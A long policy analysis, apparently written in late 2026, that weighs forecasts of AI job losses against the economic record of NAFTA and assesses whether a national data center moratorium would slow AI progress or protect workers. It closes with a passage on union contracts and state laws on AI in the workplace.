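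Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft gave a shorter timeline in his forecast for white-collar work, 18 months. Shapero dated the forecast to February 2026, so that period ends in August 2027.

### What would settle the question

The jobs report for August 2027 is due on 3 September 2027, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). If office employment is still close to its present level, Suleyman's forecast will have failed as a prediction about jobs, even if AI can do most office tasks by then.

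Sanders's predictions run until 2036, but they can be checked earlier. If factory jobs disappeared at a steady rate, about 2.5 million would be gone by April 2028. Losses could come later and faster, as the programming example suggests, but the longer employment holds up, the more suddenly it would have to fall. For drivers, the number of driverless vehicles on the road will be a better early sign than employment, because companies have to build the vehicles before they can replace drivers.

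The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks payroll figures by age and exposure to AI. If AI is the cause, the gap for young workers should keep growing as models improve, and should probably spread to workers in their late twenties. If the gap closes while companies are using more AI, another cause becomes more likely.

Finding the cause will take better data on how companies use AI. Economists can compare firms that adopt it with firms that don't, but a company may adopt AI because it is already growing or in trouble. Sanders's staff proposed requiring employers to report layoffs caused by automation. Congress could require this without pausing AI development, and the reports could start within months. They would not count people a company decided not to hire, so economists would still need payroll records by age and occupation.

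## Is NAFTA a good comparison?

Nobody can yet say how many jobs AI will eliminate, so on 16 April Shawn Fain of the UAW compared it with NAFTA, an economic shock whose effects are already known. From January 1994, NAFTA phased out nearly all barriers to trade and investment among the United States, Canada and Mexico. The United States and Canada had already mostly opened their markets to each other, so the main change was free trade with Mexico.

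In remarks quoted by the Miami Herald, Fain said leaders told American workers that NAFTA would create millions of jobs and raise living standards everywhere, and that anyone who lost out would get retraining. Instead, he said, the result was "millions of jobs and thousands of communities destroyed," the Rust Belt (the old industrial region around the Great Lakes) and "an angry working class that is ready to burn it all down." He said the "same greedy corporate power brokers" now want workers to believe that losing millions more jobs to AI will be a good thing. If AI is only going to eliminate the jobs that survived NAFTA, he said, it is "a nonstarter."

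His conclusion, which he only partly stated but his other demands imply, is that workers should not trust these promises without guarantees. Because the argument is about trust, it can hold even if AI differs from a trade deal in some ways. But the promises about NAFTA must have failed, and for reasons that still apply.

### The promises of 1993

The UAW's *Trade and the American Dream* (2026), which argues for rewriting the deal that replaced NAFTA in 2020, reports that President Clinton said NAFTA would create 200,000 American jobs by 1995. Economists Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott forecast about 170,000. Fain's "millions" therefore exaggerates what NAFTA's best-known supporters promised.

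Their forecasts still failed. Hufbauer and Schott expected the United States to run a trade surplus with Mexico of $7 billion to $9 billion a year through the 1990s. It had a deficit within two years, and by 2010 the deficit was $97 billion, according to *Heading South* (Scott 2011), an Economic Policy Institute paper.

In September 1993 the White House released a letter in which 283 economists, 12 of them Nobel laureates, called the fear of an exodus of jobs to Mexico "without basis." One of their reasons was that tariffs would fall too gradually to cause job losses. But half of all American tariffs on Mexican goods went to zero in NAFTA's first year (Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, 2021, *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals*).

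### How many jobs NAFTA cost

Scott estimated that trade with Mexico had displaced a net 682,900 American jobs by 2010. He calculated how many workers it would have taken to make the imports from Mexico in the United States (1,474,800) and subtracted the number whose jobs depended on exports to Mexico (791,900). The result is about 0.5% of American employment and well short of "millions," even though it comes from the Economic Policy Institute, one of NAFTA's leading critics.

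In *The Effects of NAFTA on U.S.-Mexican Trade and GDP* (2003), Bruce Arnold of the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office estimated how much of the trade would have happened without the agreement. In 1994 and 1995, the peso crashed and Mexico fell into a deep recession, so Mexicans bought fewer American goods, while Americans bought more Mexican goods because their own economy was booming. Arnold used a statistical model to remove these influences. He concluded that 91% of the growth in US imports from Mexico between 1993 and 2001 would have happened without NAFTA, and that the agreement had little effect on employment.

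The Congressional Research Service's *The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA)* (2017) likewise found neither the huge job losses that critics had feared nor the large gains that supporters had predicted. Trade with Mexico equaled only 1.4% of the American economy in 1994. By Arnold's figures, the average American tariff on Mexican goods was 2.1% before NAFTA, so on average the agreement had little protection to remove.

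These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Scott counted the jobs displaced by the whole trade deficit with Mexico, whatever caused it, while Arnold tried to isolate NAFTA's part. Jobs can also be displaced without a fall in the number of Americans with jobs. In Scott's example, a hundred factory workers in Ohio or Pennsylvania lose their jobs and employers in Las Vegas hire a hundred construction workers. His count is then 100, though national employment hasn't changed. He thought only 116,400 of his 682,900 displaced jobs were likely to be losses for the economy as a whole, because they were displaced between 2007 and 2010, when employers elsewhere weren't hiring.

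Arnold's study doesn't settle the question either. His data end in 2001, and about 480,000 of the job losses Scott counts came after 2000. He also did not examine investment in detail. Scott thinks investment mattered most to business, because NAFTA protected foreign companies from the Mexican government and so made it safer to build factories in Mexico. Foreign direct investment in Mexico averaged 1% of the country's economy from 1980 to 1993 and 2.9% from 1994 to 2007.

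### The places that lost

A small national effect can hide large local ones. *Looking for Local Labor Market Effects of NAFTA* (Hakobyan and McLaren, 2016) found that the agreement dramatically slowed wage growth for blue-collar workers in the most affected industries and places. Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues (2024) found large and lasting job losses in counties that depended on vulnerable industries.

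Both teams scored each place by the tariffs that protected its industries in 1990. They gave more weight to industries that employed many local workers and in which Mexico was already a strong exporter. For example, a county might have 1,000 people making clothes, protected by a 15% tariff, and 1,000 making machinery, protected by a 3% tariff. If Mexico is twice as strong in clothing as in machinery, clothing gets two-thirds of the weight and the county scores 11%, roughly the protection it is about to lose. In the 2021 version of the county study, the most exposed quarter of counties averaged 7.7% and the least exposed quarter averaged 0.3%.

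By 2000, employment in the most exposed quarter of counties had fallen by roughly 4 to 7% relative to the least exposed, or about two or three jobs for every 100 working-age residents. Employment in the two groups had moved together before 1994, so the gap was not just the continuation of an old decline. The population of the exposed counties kept growing at the same rate as everywhere else, so people were not leaving to find work elsewhere.

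The wage figures come from an earlier version of the other study, by McLaren and Hakobyan (2010). Over the 1990s, the wages of high-school dropouts grew by up to 8 percentage points less in the most exposed places than in places with no protection to lose. Wage growth was 16 points slower in the industries that quickly lost the most protection. College graduates hardly suffered, and the effect on the average worker was close to zero.

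NAFTA hurt some workers who had never competed with Mexico. The economists describe a woman who works at a diner in a small South Carolina town that makes clothes and shoes. When the shoe factory lays people off, some of them apply for jobs like hers, and her wages fall. If AI displaces office workers, it could also lower wages in jobs that AI can't do.

These studies compare places with one another, so they can't show how many jobs the country lost. But they support the local part of Fain's story and explain how "NAFTA destroyed my town" and "NAFTA barely affected employment" can both be true.

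### The Rust Belt, China and robots

The counties most exposed to NAFTA were disproportionately in the South, where factories made textiles, clothing and shoes. Fain's Rust Belt was in trouble well before 1994. Chrysler needed federal loan guarantees in 1979, and according to the UAW's own paper, union membership was declining by the 1980s. Residents of Youngstown, Ohio, remember a plant whose equipment went to Mexico, but the town's decline began long before that.

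This doesn't show that NAFTA was harmless in the car industry. The American tariff on cars was only 2.5%, so a score based on American tariffs misses most of NAFTA's effect there. NAFTA also removed Mexico's own restrictions on carmakers, which made it easier to build cars in Mexico and sell them in the United States. According to the UAW, the United States lost 17% of its assembly plants between 1994 and 2016, while the number in Mexico nearly doubled. Scott, who worked from trade flows, ranked Michigan as the hardest-hit state, with 43,600 jobs displaced, or 1% of its employment. *Local-Labor-Market Effects of NAFTA* (Hakobyan and McLaren, 2018), a preliminary paper, found that blue-collar wages also grew more slowly where Mexico had cut its tariffs on American goods. Those cuts should have helped workers, so lower American tariffs were probably not the only cause of the slower wage growth.

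NAFTA could also hurt workers who kept their jobs, because their employer could threaten to leave. Brookings' *Challenges and opportunities for the North American auto industry* describes companies using such threats to defeat union drives, though it attributes some of the job losses in auto parts to uncompetitive products and processes. Sometimes the company did build in Mexico. Workers at Mack Trucks in Pennsylvania and Maryland won a strong contract after a 39-day strike in 2023, and less than six months later the company announced that its new plant would be in Mexico. An employer could similarly threaten to replace workers with AI, and the threat might work even if the AI couldn't do their jobs.

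The big national losses came later and had other causes too. The country had more factory jobs in 2000 than in 1993. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and factory employment then fell by about a third in a decade. In a UAW statement on trade, Fain cited "5 million manufacturing jobs lost since NAFTA," while the union's June paper gives 4.2 million. Both figures count jobs lost since the agreement, whatever the cause, and the union attributes the total in its June paper to NAFTA and China together.

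Choi and colleagues could separate NAFTA's effects from those of Chinese imports fairly well, because the imports took off about eight years later and hit only partly overlapping places. Their estimates barely changed when they allowed for each county's exposure to China, or for its reliance on manufacturing, which should capture automation that affected factories everywhere. Allowing for differences in education mattered more, but a large effect remained. So neither Chinese imports nor automation can explain the extra losses in the counties most exposed to NAFTA. Either could still have eliminated more factory jobs nationally than NAFTA did, which is awkward for Fain because factory automation resembles AI more than a trade agreement does.

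### What happened to the retraining

In 1962, Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered retraining to workers displaced by trade, and it expanded the program in 1974. The law that put NAFTA into effect added a separate program for those displaced by trade with Mexico and Canada.

If a clothing factory closed and laid off 200 people, at least three of them had to petition the Labor Department within a year. An investigator then decided whether the group qualified. If it did, each worker still had to apply at a local employment office. Those approved could receive training, income support, and help with the cost of looking for work or moving. The woman in the diner would have had no claim, and the UAW complains that even when a carmaker moved a whole plant to Mexico, only the workers directly involved in production could qualify.

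Few people used it. In the most exposed counties, petitions rose by at most 0.13 per 100 workers, which Choi and colleagues calculated would cover about 5% of the lost jobs. The true share is probably higher, since this calculation appears to compare one year's petitions with job losses from several years. Even added up over those years, though, petitions would fall well short of the losses. More people also went onto federal disability benefits, but on the most generous estimate the increase in awards was less than 10% of the job losses.

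Researchers disagree about how much Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) helped participants. The Labor Department paid for a nine-year evaluation of the program under its 2002 rules. The evaluators matched participants with similar workers outside the program and surveyed them four years later (Berk, *Did TAA Improve Participants' Outcomes?*, 2013). After reviewing this and other evaluations for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Muhlhausen found no evidence that the training had raised participants' earnings (*Trade Adjustment Assistance*, 2013).

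The economist Benjamin Hyman got a more favorable result in 2018, which Choi and colleagues summarize. Some Labor Department investigators were more lenient than others, so whether a group of workers qualified depended partly on which investigator it happened to get. This let Hyman compare workers whose cases differed mainly by luck. He found that qualifying helped workers at first, but the effect seemed to fade within ten years.

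Hyman's method is the more convincing of the two. A matched comparison can adjust for age, schooling and past pay, but it may miss that a laid-off textile worker often lives in a town where every other mill is closing. Participants might then do worse than their matches even if the program helped them. But benefits that fade within ten years are still much less than a new career.

Congress let the program lapse in 2022. It would not have helped most people displaced by AI anyway, because applicants had to show that they had lost their jobs to trade.

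### What one displaced worker loses

An American autoworker now earns $35.30 an hour on average, according to the UAW. At 40 hours a week, that is about $73,400 a year. Scott cites research by the economist Lori Kletzer, which found that displaced manufacturing workers who got new jobs earned 11 to 13% less on average.

An autoworker who is out of work for six months and then finds a job that pays 12% less, or about $64,600 a year, loses about $41,100 in the first year and $8,800 in each year after that. After ten years, she has lost about $120,000, not counting unemployment pay or any raises she would have had. Even if retraining got her back to her old wage at the end of the second year, she would already have lost about $50,000.

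She is also one of the luckier ones, because more than a third of displaced manufacturing workers left the labor force, according to the same research. If three autoworkers lose their jobs, and two find work at 12% less pay while the third never works again, their combined pay falls from about $220,000 a year to $129,000. This is a rough estimate of the damage, since some of those who left had presumably reached retirement age.

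National employment figures would show almost none of it if other employers hired three people elsewhere. This is the best reason to take Fain's comparison seriously even if forecasts of mass unemployment prove wrong.

### The anger

Election results reflect the working-class anger Fain describes. The most exposed counties had voted solidly Democratic in House elections, giving Republicans only 38% of the vote at the start of the 1990s. By around 2000, the Republican share had risen by 4.4 points relative to the least exposed counties, and the most exposed counties were voting at least as Republican as the rest of the country. In surveys that questioned the same people twice, a significant share of those who opposed free trade in 1992 had also moved toward the Republicans by 1994.

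NAFTA was not the only reason for the shift, which was larger among white voters and social conservatives. Many of them may have stayed with the Democrats mainly for the party's economic policies, and they had less reason to stay after a Democratic president pushed NAFTA through.

Voters punished Clinton's party for NAFTA, even though Republicans in Congress had given it more support. By the UAW's count, 59% of Democrats voted against the agreement and only 24% of Republicans did. Voters may likewise blame whichever party holds the White House when AI causes visible layoffs, whatever its members in Congress have said about data centers.

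But voters may also need something to blame. NAFTA had a close vote in Congress and a televised debate between Vice President Al Gore and Ross Perot that set a viewing record for CNN. The opening to China affected total imports more, but the evening news covered it much less, and studies of its effect on American voting have had mixed results. AI has had no vote like NAFTA's. Layoffs that happen one office at a time, for reasons the employer doesn't announce, could do a lot of harm without producing a movement against them.

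### The same people making the same promises?

Fain's argument is weaker here. More than 2,700 companies and trade associations joined the main business lobby for NAFTA, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not exist yet. He has a better case against the companies that employ his members. Stellantis moved production from its plant in Belvidere, Illinois, to Toluca, Mexico, in 2023, so a worker from Belvidere would have good reason to ask what the company's AI deal with Microsoft is for.

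The promises about jobs differ too. NAFTA's supporters denied that many jobs would leave, while several heads of AI companies have publicly predicted large losses. In both cases, people were promised that everyone would share the gains. Fain doubts it because, as he told Axios and the other reporters there, "a handful of billionaires want all the profits."

He could make more of this difference. In 1993 a politician could say that workers didn't need much protection because few would lose their jobs, but a politician who believes what the AI companies now say can't make that argument.

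### How the AI shock would differ

NAFTA's negotiators published a schedule for phasing out each industry's tariffs, mostly over ten years, so people could see in advance when an industry would lose protection. McLaren and Hakobyan found that less-educated workers began leaving places where industries were still due to lose protection, and that wages there rose because workers had become scarcer. AI has no such schedule, so a 19-year-old choosing a degree has to guess which jobs will still exist in 2030. An employer can also install new software in hundreds of offices at once.

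AI would also hit different people. NAFTA mostly hurt factory workers without degrees, in places built around one or two industries. The signs of harm from AI so far are among young office workers, many of them graduates, and offices are spread across the country. A city with hundreds of employers can absorb layoffs better than a mill town. But if AI affects most cities at the same time, fewer places will have jobs for the people laid off.

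The possible scale also differs. Scott's estimate averages about 40,000 jobs a year, while the Sanders staff's forecast for AI and automation averages nearly 10 million. NAFTA is far too small a precedent if even a tenth of that forecast comes true.

When a factory moved to Saltillo, someone in Mexico did the work, usually for much lower pay, so the UAW can ask for the work back. Its demand on trade is "Build Here to Sell Here," with tariffs for companies that refuse. No tariff will bring back a job that software does in Ohio. Some of the money Americans spent on Mexican goods also came back as orders for American exports. Software doesn't buy anything, so any new jobs would have to come from what its owners and customers do with the money they save.

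On the other hand, AI may produce much more money to share than NAFTA did. One estimate cited by Choi and colleagues put NAFTA's benefit to the United States at 0.08%, or $40 a year for someone with an income of $50,000. That is a very small gain compared with the damage to places like the South Carolina mill towns. If AI's gains are equally small, it will be hard to justify large losses for anyone. If they are as large as the AI companies expect, the country can afford to compensate people far better than it did in the 1990s, and Congress can tax much of the money because American companies will hold it.

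### What a guarantee has to do

Unions have tried once before to replace NAFTA's promises with guarantees. The Trump administration consulted them when it negotiated NAFTA's successor, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, and included some of their ideas. Under one rule, carmakers could sell across the borders without tariffs only if they did part of their production in plants with decent pay. The negotiators expected this to bring some work back to the United States and Canada.

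The UAW now calls the agreement a "paper tiger." Carmakers that broke the rule faced a tariff of only 2.5%, or $750 on a $30,000 car, and often paid it instead of complying. Mexican autoworkers earn $5.70 an hour on average, $29.60 less than Americans, so a company that moved more than about 25 hours of work per car to Mexico would save more in wages than it paid in tariffs.

The same arithmetic would apply to a rule about AI. A $5,000 fine will not deter an employer that saves $60,000 a year by replacing a clerk.

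## Would halting data centers slow AI or protect workers?

Sanders's moratorium does not penalize employers that replace workers with software. It could protect those workers only indirectly, if having fewer data centers slowed AI progress and slower progress meant fewer lost jobs.

A national freeze that stopped computing power from growing for a year would probably delay more capable models by several months. It would do much less to protect people whose work existing models can do.

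### Computing power and better methods

AI models improve mainly because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of it. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Methods have improved more slowly, by roughly three- or fourfold a year according to three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). A threefold improvement means a company can train an equally good model with a third of the computing power.

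The two gains multiply. If computing grows fivefold and methods improve 3.5-fold, the result is like having 17.5 times as much computing with the old methods.

But better methods also depend on computing, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which computing for experiments is the only limit on new methods. It measures progress by how long a person would need to do the software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of task length.

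They checked part of this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same methods but different amounts of computing. Task length rose with computing at a similar rate in both families, but the researchers did not consider two families decisive.

Some methods also work better at a larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed about an eighth as much computing to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher level. The models tested were tiny, so applying the result to the largest ones takes a lot of extrapolation.

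If most good methods are like this, a freeze on computing would also reduce what companies gain from new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how progress could then stall, but it also suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit ever-larger computers because companies kept giving them larger computers. With a fixed supply, they might look for different methods.

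### What a one-year freeze would do

Suppose a freeze keeps training computing level in a year when it would have grown fivefold, while methods still improve 3.5-fold, the rate Whitfill and his colleagues estimated. With computing growing too, the industry would have made a 3.5-fold gain in a little over five months, so the freeze would set it back nearly seven months.

The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions. In every case, a normal year would have brought a 17.5-fold gain.

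| What happens during the freeze | Gain over the year | Equivalent months of normal progress | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computing stays level and methods improve as usual | 3.5-fold | 5.3 | 6.7 months |
| Training computing stays level and methods improve half as fast | 1.9-fold | 2.6 | 9.4 months |
| Companies double training computing by taking it from other uses, and methods improve as usual | 7-fold | 8.2 | 3.8 months |

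The last case is realistic, at least for a while. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that leading companies could keep increasing the computing power used for training fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of the computing power they had. They can make this shift only once, and they may have made part of it since the estimate.

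Growth in computing power might slow even without a law. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is now growing 2.5-fold a year. If the computing power used for training would otherwise grow only at that rate, a freeze would delay progress by about five months, assuming methods kept improving as usual.

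The delay could be shorter if AI systems can do much of the research and find better methods without more computing, because progress would then depend less on new data centers. Whitfill and his colleagues assumed that this would not happen. Companies could also shorten the delay by buying chips during the freeze, storing them and installing them as soon as it ended.

All these figures assume that the freeze takes effect immediately, as it would under Sanders's bill, which would stop even half-built projects. Exempting those projects would make a big difference. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) found that builders had already started roughly three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states, but that most of the capacity expected in 2028 was not yet under construction.

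If the bill's ban on upgrades is interpreted loosely, data center owners could also shorten the delay by installing better chips in existing buildings. AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI.

### Why Anthropic's six weeks is a poor guide

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. At that rate, a one-year halt would delay them by about three weeks. But Anthropic postponed only one training run, and its supply of computing kept growing. A national halt would limit the supply for every American company, including the computing they use for experiments. Lifland also thinks the estimate is slightly too low even for Anthropic's delay.

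It shows that a company loses little by delaying one step if it can continue the others. Halting construction would likewise leave researchers free to use every finished data center.

Limiting how companies use their computing might slow AI more than halting data centers would. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use no more than 15% of their computing to make models more capable. In their illustrative example, a company starts at 64%. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year, though they are not very confident in the details. Their proposal wouldn't require anyone to stop building data centers.

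### Would the building move abroad?

Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, but construction continued in the region. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have together committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, Purser wrote in Asterisk. She expects an American moratorium to push construction abroad in the same way, and points to the Gulf states as eager hosts. OpenAI has already announced a one-gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates, roughly enough power for a million American homes.

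The United States would be much harder to replace than Singapore. Purser cites a projection that capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 in five years. American builders expect to add about 38 gigawatts in 2027 alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). At that rate, the Middle East's projected five-year growth would replace about three weeks of American construction. American money could speed up building in the Middle East, but a gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

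New sites abroad would also need chips. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the bill would ban exporting these chips for AI use to almost every country. An American company could still rent computers already installed abroad, but it would have trouble adding more.

Purser's objection is stronger in the long run, because export controls give other countries a reason to make their own chips and use them more efficiently, as China has been doing. She also doubts that the United States should use its shrinking lead in chips to press foreign governments to adopt American labor and environmental standards. A state moratorium has no export ban behind it, so companies could build their data centers elsewhere from the start.

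### The halts that have happened

Local opposition led developers to cancel more than 25 data center projects in 2025, according to an analysis by the energy news site Heatmap, cited in Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* (2026). These projects represented more than $50 billion of spending and made up about 40% of those that met local opposition.

In Howell Township, Michigan, more than 100 people spoke against a data center at a meeting that lasted past 2 a.m. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. The township imposed a six-month moratorium in November 2025, and the developer later withdrew.

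Other projects moved. After withdrawing from Matthews, North Carolina, a developer proposed a similar project about 100 miles north, in Stokes County. One reader of Understanding AI's article doubted that this was simply a move, because the new site was 1,800 acres and the old one only 120. If the reader's figures are right, the data center that Matthews residents got rid of may be replaced by a much larger one.

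New York's July moratorium stops new large projects for a year, and at least 12 states had considered temporary bans by the spring. According to Barkin and colleagues, a freeze on permits from Texas's environmental regulator has become the biggest single risk to American construction.

Voters then passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers in November, by Giella's count. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 measures two days after the election, and restrictions won in all but one. Giella's later count probably includes measures missing from Trapnell's.

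Ohio had 21 of the 41. Four of its communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned them outright. Illinois had seven, some of them only advisory.

These votes show how unpopular data centers have become, but so far local bans have stopped little construction. In October, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined more than 300 local moratoriums, project by project. Tom's Hardware reports that about 21 gigawatts of planned data centers were in the affected areas, but the moratoriums were likely to delay only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts. Most of the other moratoriums did not cover a project's site or the permit it needed, or were not in force at the relevant time. The count excludes the Texas freeze and predates the November votes.

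That is about 6% of what American builders expect to add in 2027, too little to slow AI noticeably. The effect could be larger from 2028. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) cites an estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states backing a pause.

### Would workers gain from the delay?

Employers could keep replacing workers with existing models throughout a freeze. MacCarthy and Klaus think those models are already capable enough for almost all normal business uses. They note that spending on Fable 5, which they call Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has leveled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. The price may deter some customers, but many are evidently satisfied with a cheaper model. Software firms can also make an existing model more useful without retraining it, for example by connecting it to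 a company's records and adding checks on its work.

A freeze could even speed up employers' adoption of AI. MacCarthy and Klaus expect scarcer computing to make training more expensive, so AI companies would put less effort into new models and more into selling the ones they have. They present this as good news for the companies, but it might be bad for workers such as clerks, whose employers could buy those models to do their work.

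A development pause could have a similar effect. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the government could enforce a temporary pause by making companies use all their computing to serve customers. That would stop them from training better models, but it would give employers far more access to existing ones. Larsen and Dean give an example of their milder proposal in which the share of computing that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%.

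The moratorium would at least limit total data center capacity, which could make AI more expensive to use. Employers do respond to cost. MacCarthy and Klaus report that companies are moving to cheaper models, and that Goldman Sachs has barred non-engineers from advanced AI tools, partly because of the expense.

But the price of computing would have to rise a lot to save most jobs. Suppose software needs $3,000 of computing a year to do the work of a clerk who costs $60,000. If scarcity tripled the price, the employer would pay $9,000 and still save $51,000. Meanwhile, the cost of running AI at a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. A freeze would slow that fall, because some of it comes from better chips, but better methods would keep lowering the cost. Scarcity would mainly protect people whose work takes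 so much computing that the software already costs nearly as much as they do.

The workers most likely to gain are those whose jobs existing models can't do. For example, if a paralegal earning $60,000 a year would lose her job to a model due in 2028, a seven-month delay would let her earn another $35,000 and give her more time to find other work. She would still lose the job, but she would benefit from the delay even if Congress did nothing with the time.

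A delay like this may be possible without halting construction. Lifland's group estimates, with high uncertainty, that Amodei's proposed waiting period for using new models in AI research would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months.

There is no direct evidence that halting data centers saves jobs elsewhere in the economy. The halts so far have been too small and too recent to test this, and a local ban doesn't stop local employers from using a data center in another state.

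### What a halt would cost

The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that data center construction has raised US GDP by about 0.3%. That is roughly $95 billion a year, or about $280 per American. The figure is small compared with the almost $700 billion that Sanders said four companies were spending this year, because most of the money goes to imports. Furman put the gain at about 0.6% when he included the stock market boom that came with the construction.

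A halt would quickly put most of the 0.3% at risk, though some of the workers and materials would go to other projects. The effect on share prices is harder to predict. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reports that companies signed $1.3 trillion of data center leases in 2026, so a sudden stop could leave lenders and landlords with large losses.

Critics of New York's ban expect wider harm. The R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* (2026) lists lost investment, fewer jobs, lower tax revenue and the loss of possibly life-saving innovations. Schrager (2026), in *Expect more data center moratoriums*, thinks AI may be close to improving itself, which could transform the economy at an exponential rate. If so, a halt could cost far more than $95 billion a year. But Sanders fears the same development, so this argument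 will not persuade anyone who shares his view of the danger.

But the industry may be building too much. The advisory firm Gartner estimated in October that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. The analyst Paul Kedrosky, quoted by MacCarthy and Klaus, thinks the backlash might save AI companies "from themselves." If many of the planned data centers would have lost money, canceling them would cost the country less than the spending figures suggest.

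### The halt as a bargaining threat

The moratorium may help workers more as a threat than as a law, if the companies would accept worker protections to avoid it. Understanding AI describes the bill as possible leverage for labor, child safety and AI safety groups, which have different goals.

Threats to data center construction have already won concessions. Axios reported that Microsoft and other companies have promised not to pass higher electricity costs on to households, and that Illinois's governor has revoked data centers' tax breaks. These concessions address complaints from people who live near data centers. In the November campaigns, voters worried about energy bills, land use and AI's economic impact, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). A town can refuse a building permit until a developer pays for a power line, but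 it has no similar way to stop an insurer in another state from laying off clerks.

Congress could make that kind of bargain only if the companies believed the moratorium might pass. One forecaster quoted by Understanding AI put its chances at "less than zero." Purser calls it a messaging bill, whose only effects are on how other people respond.

Suppose a moratorium would cost the AI companies $100 billion and worker protections would cost them $5 billion. If the companies thought the moratorium had a 10% chance of passing, its expected cost would be $10 billion, and they would do better to accept the protections. At 1%, the expected cost would be $1 billion, and they would do better to oppose both.

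## Could workers be protected without a pause?

In the coverage of the April press conference, none of the seven speakers defined an adequate safety net. Sanders gave guaranteed health care and a minimum income as examples, but did not specify amounts.

The autoworker in the earlier example loses a job that paid $73,400 a year, spends six months out of work and then takes a job at 12% less pay. An adequate safety net would replace most of her wages while she looks for work, keep her insured, and make up part of the $8,800 a year she loses afterward. It would also help a 22-year-old who can't find a first job because software does the entry-level work. He hasn't lost a job, so most programs for displaced workers wouldn't cover him.

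Contracts, laws and shorter hours might also prevent some of the losses. None of these protections requires a halt to data centers, but so far they cover few workers, and the most expensive ones are only proposals.

### What contracts have won

Hollywood's writers and actors won the best-known contract terms on AI by striking in 2023. Studios can't use generative AI to replace writers or make them rewrite AI-generated scripts, Understanding AI reported. The limit on rewrites matters because they generally pay less than original work. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, won a rule that studios need an actor's informed consent to make a digital replica and must pay for it.

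The 2026 contracts kept the writers' protections and expanded the actors', but the new terms are fairly weak. Writers approved theirs by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). A company that licenses their scripts to train a commercial AI system must now notify their union, the WGA, which can ask to discuss payment. The WGA does not mention any duty to pay. The union's main concern was its health fund, which was short of money partly because the industry had fewer jobs, and a ban on replacing writers with AI does not make studios order more shows.

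The actors' new contract covers "synthetic performers," AI creations that don't copy a particular person. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*, producers state that they don't intend to use one in a human role unless it would bring "significant additional value" to the film. Saving money arguably doesn't add value to a film, but an arbitrator might have to decide whether it does. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that some members think the studios will face little constraint. The union can bargain if studios start using synthetic performers, but it can't strike over them until 2030. AI could change a lot by then, since ChatGPT was less than four years old when the actors agreed to the four-year contract.

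Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have a stronger contract, which bars fully automated equipment until 2030. They struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Their union covers nearly all the work at those ports, and observers told Bloomberg Government that unions can win limits on AI more easily when they represent most of an industry's workers.

Contracts in delivery and car manufacturing restrict employers less. In its 2023 contract with the Teamsters, UPS promised 7,500 new full-time jobs, but in October 2025 it said it had cut 34,000 operational jobs that year. It was carrying fewer packages for Amazon, and it was closing and automating buildings. The UAW's 2023 contracts with the Detroit carmakers let the union strike over plant closures, but a company can install many robots without closing a plant.

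About nine in ten employees have no union, so even the dockworkers' terms would be of little use as a national model without a law. Union contracts also mainly protect people who already have the job. An insurer that promises to keep and retrain its 40 claims clerks can still choose not to replace them when they retire. That promise doesn't help a 22-year-old applicant, and reduced hiring accounts for most of the gap for young workers so far.

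### Laws on AI at work

A law can cover workers who have no union. Most of the new state laws give workers information or a human decision-maker, but don't limit how many jobs an employer can automate.

| Measure | What it requires | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | Major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs | Introduced; lapses in January 2027 |
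| No Robot Bosses Act (federal) | Employers don't rely predominantly on automated systems for decisions about workers | Introduced, as of August 2026 |
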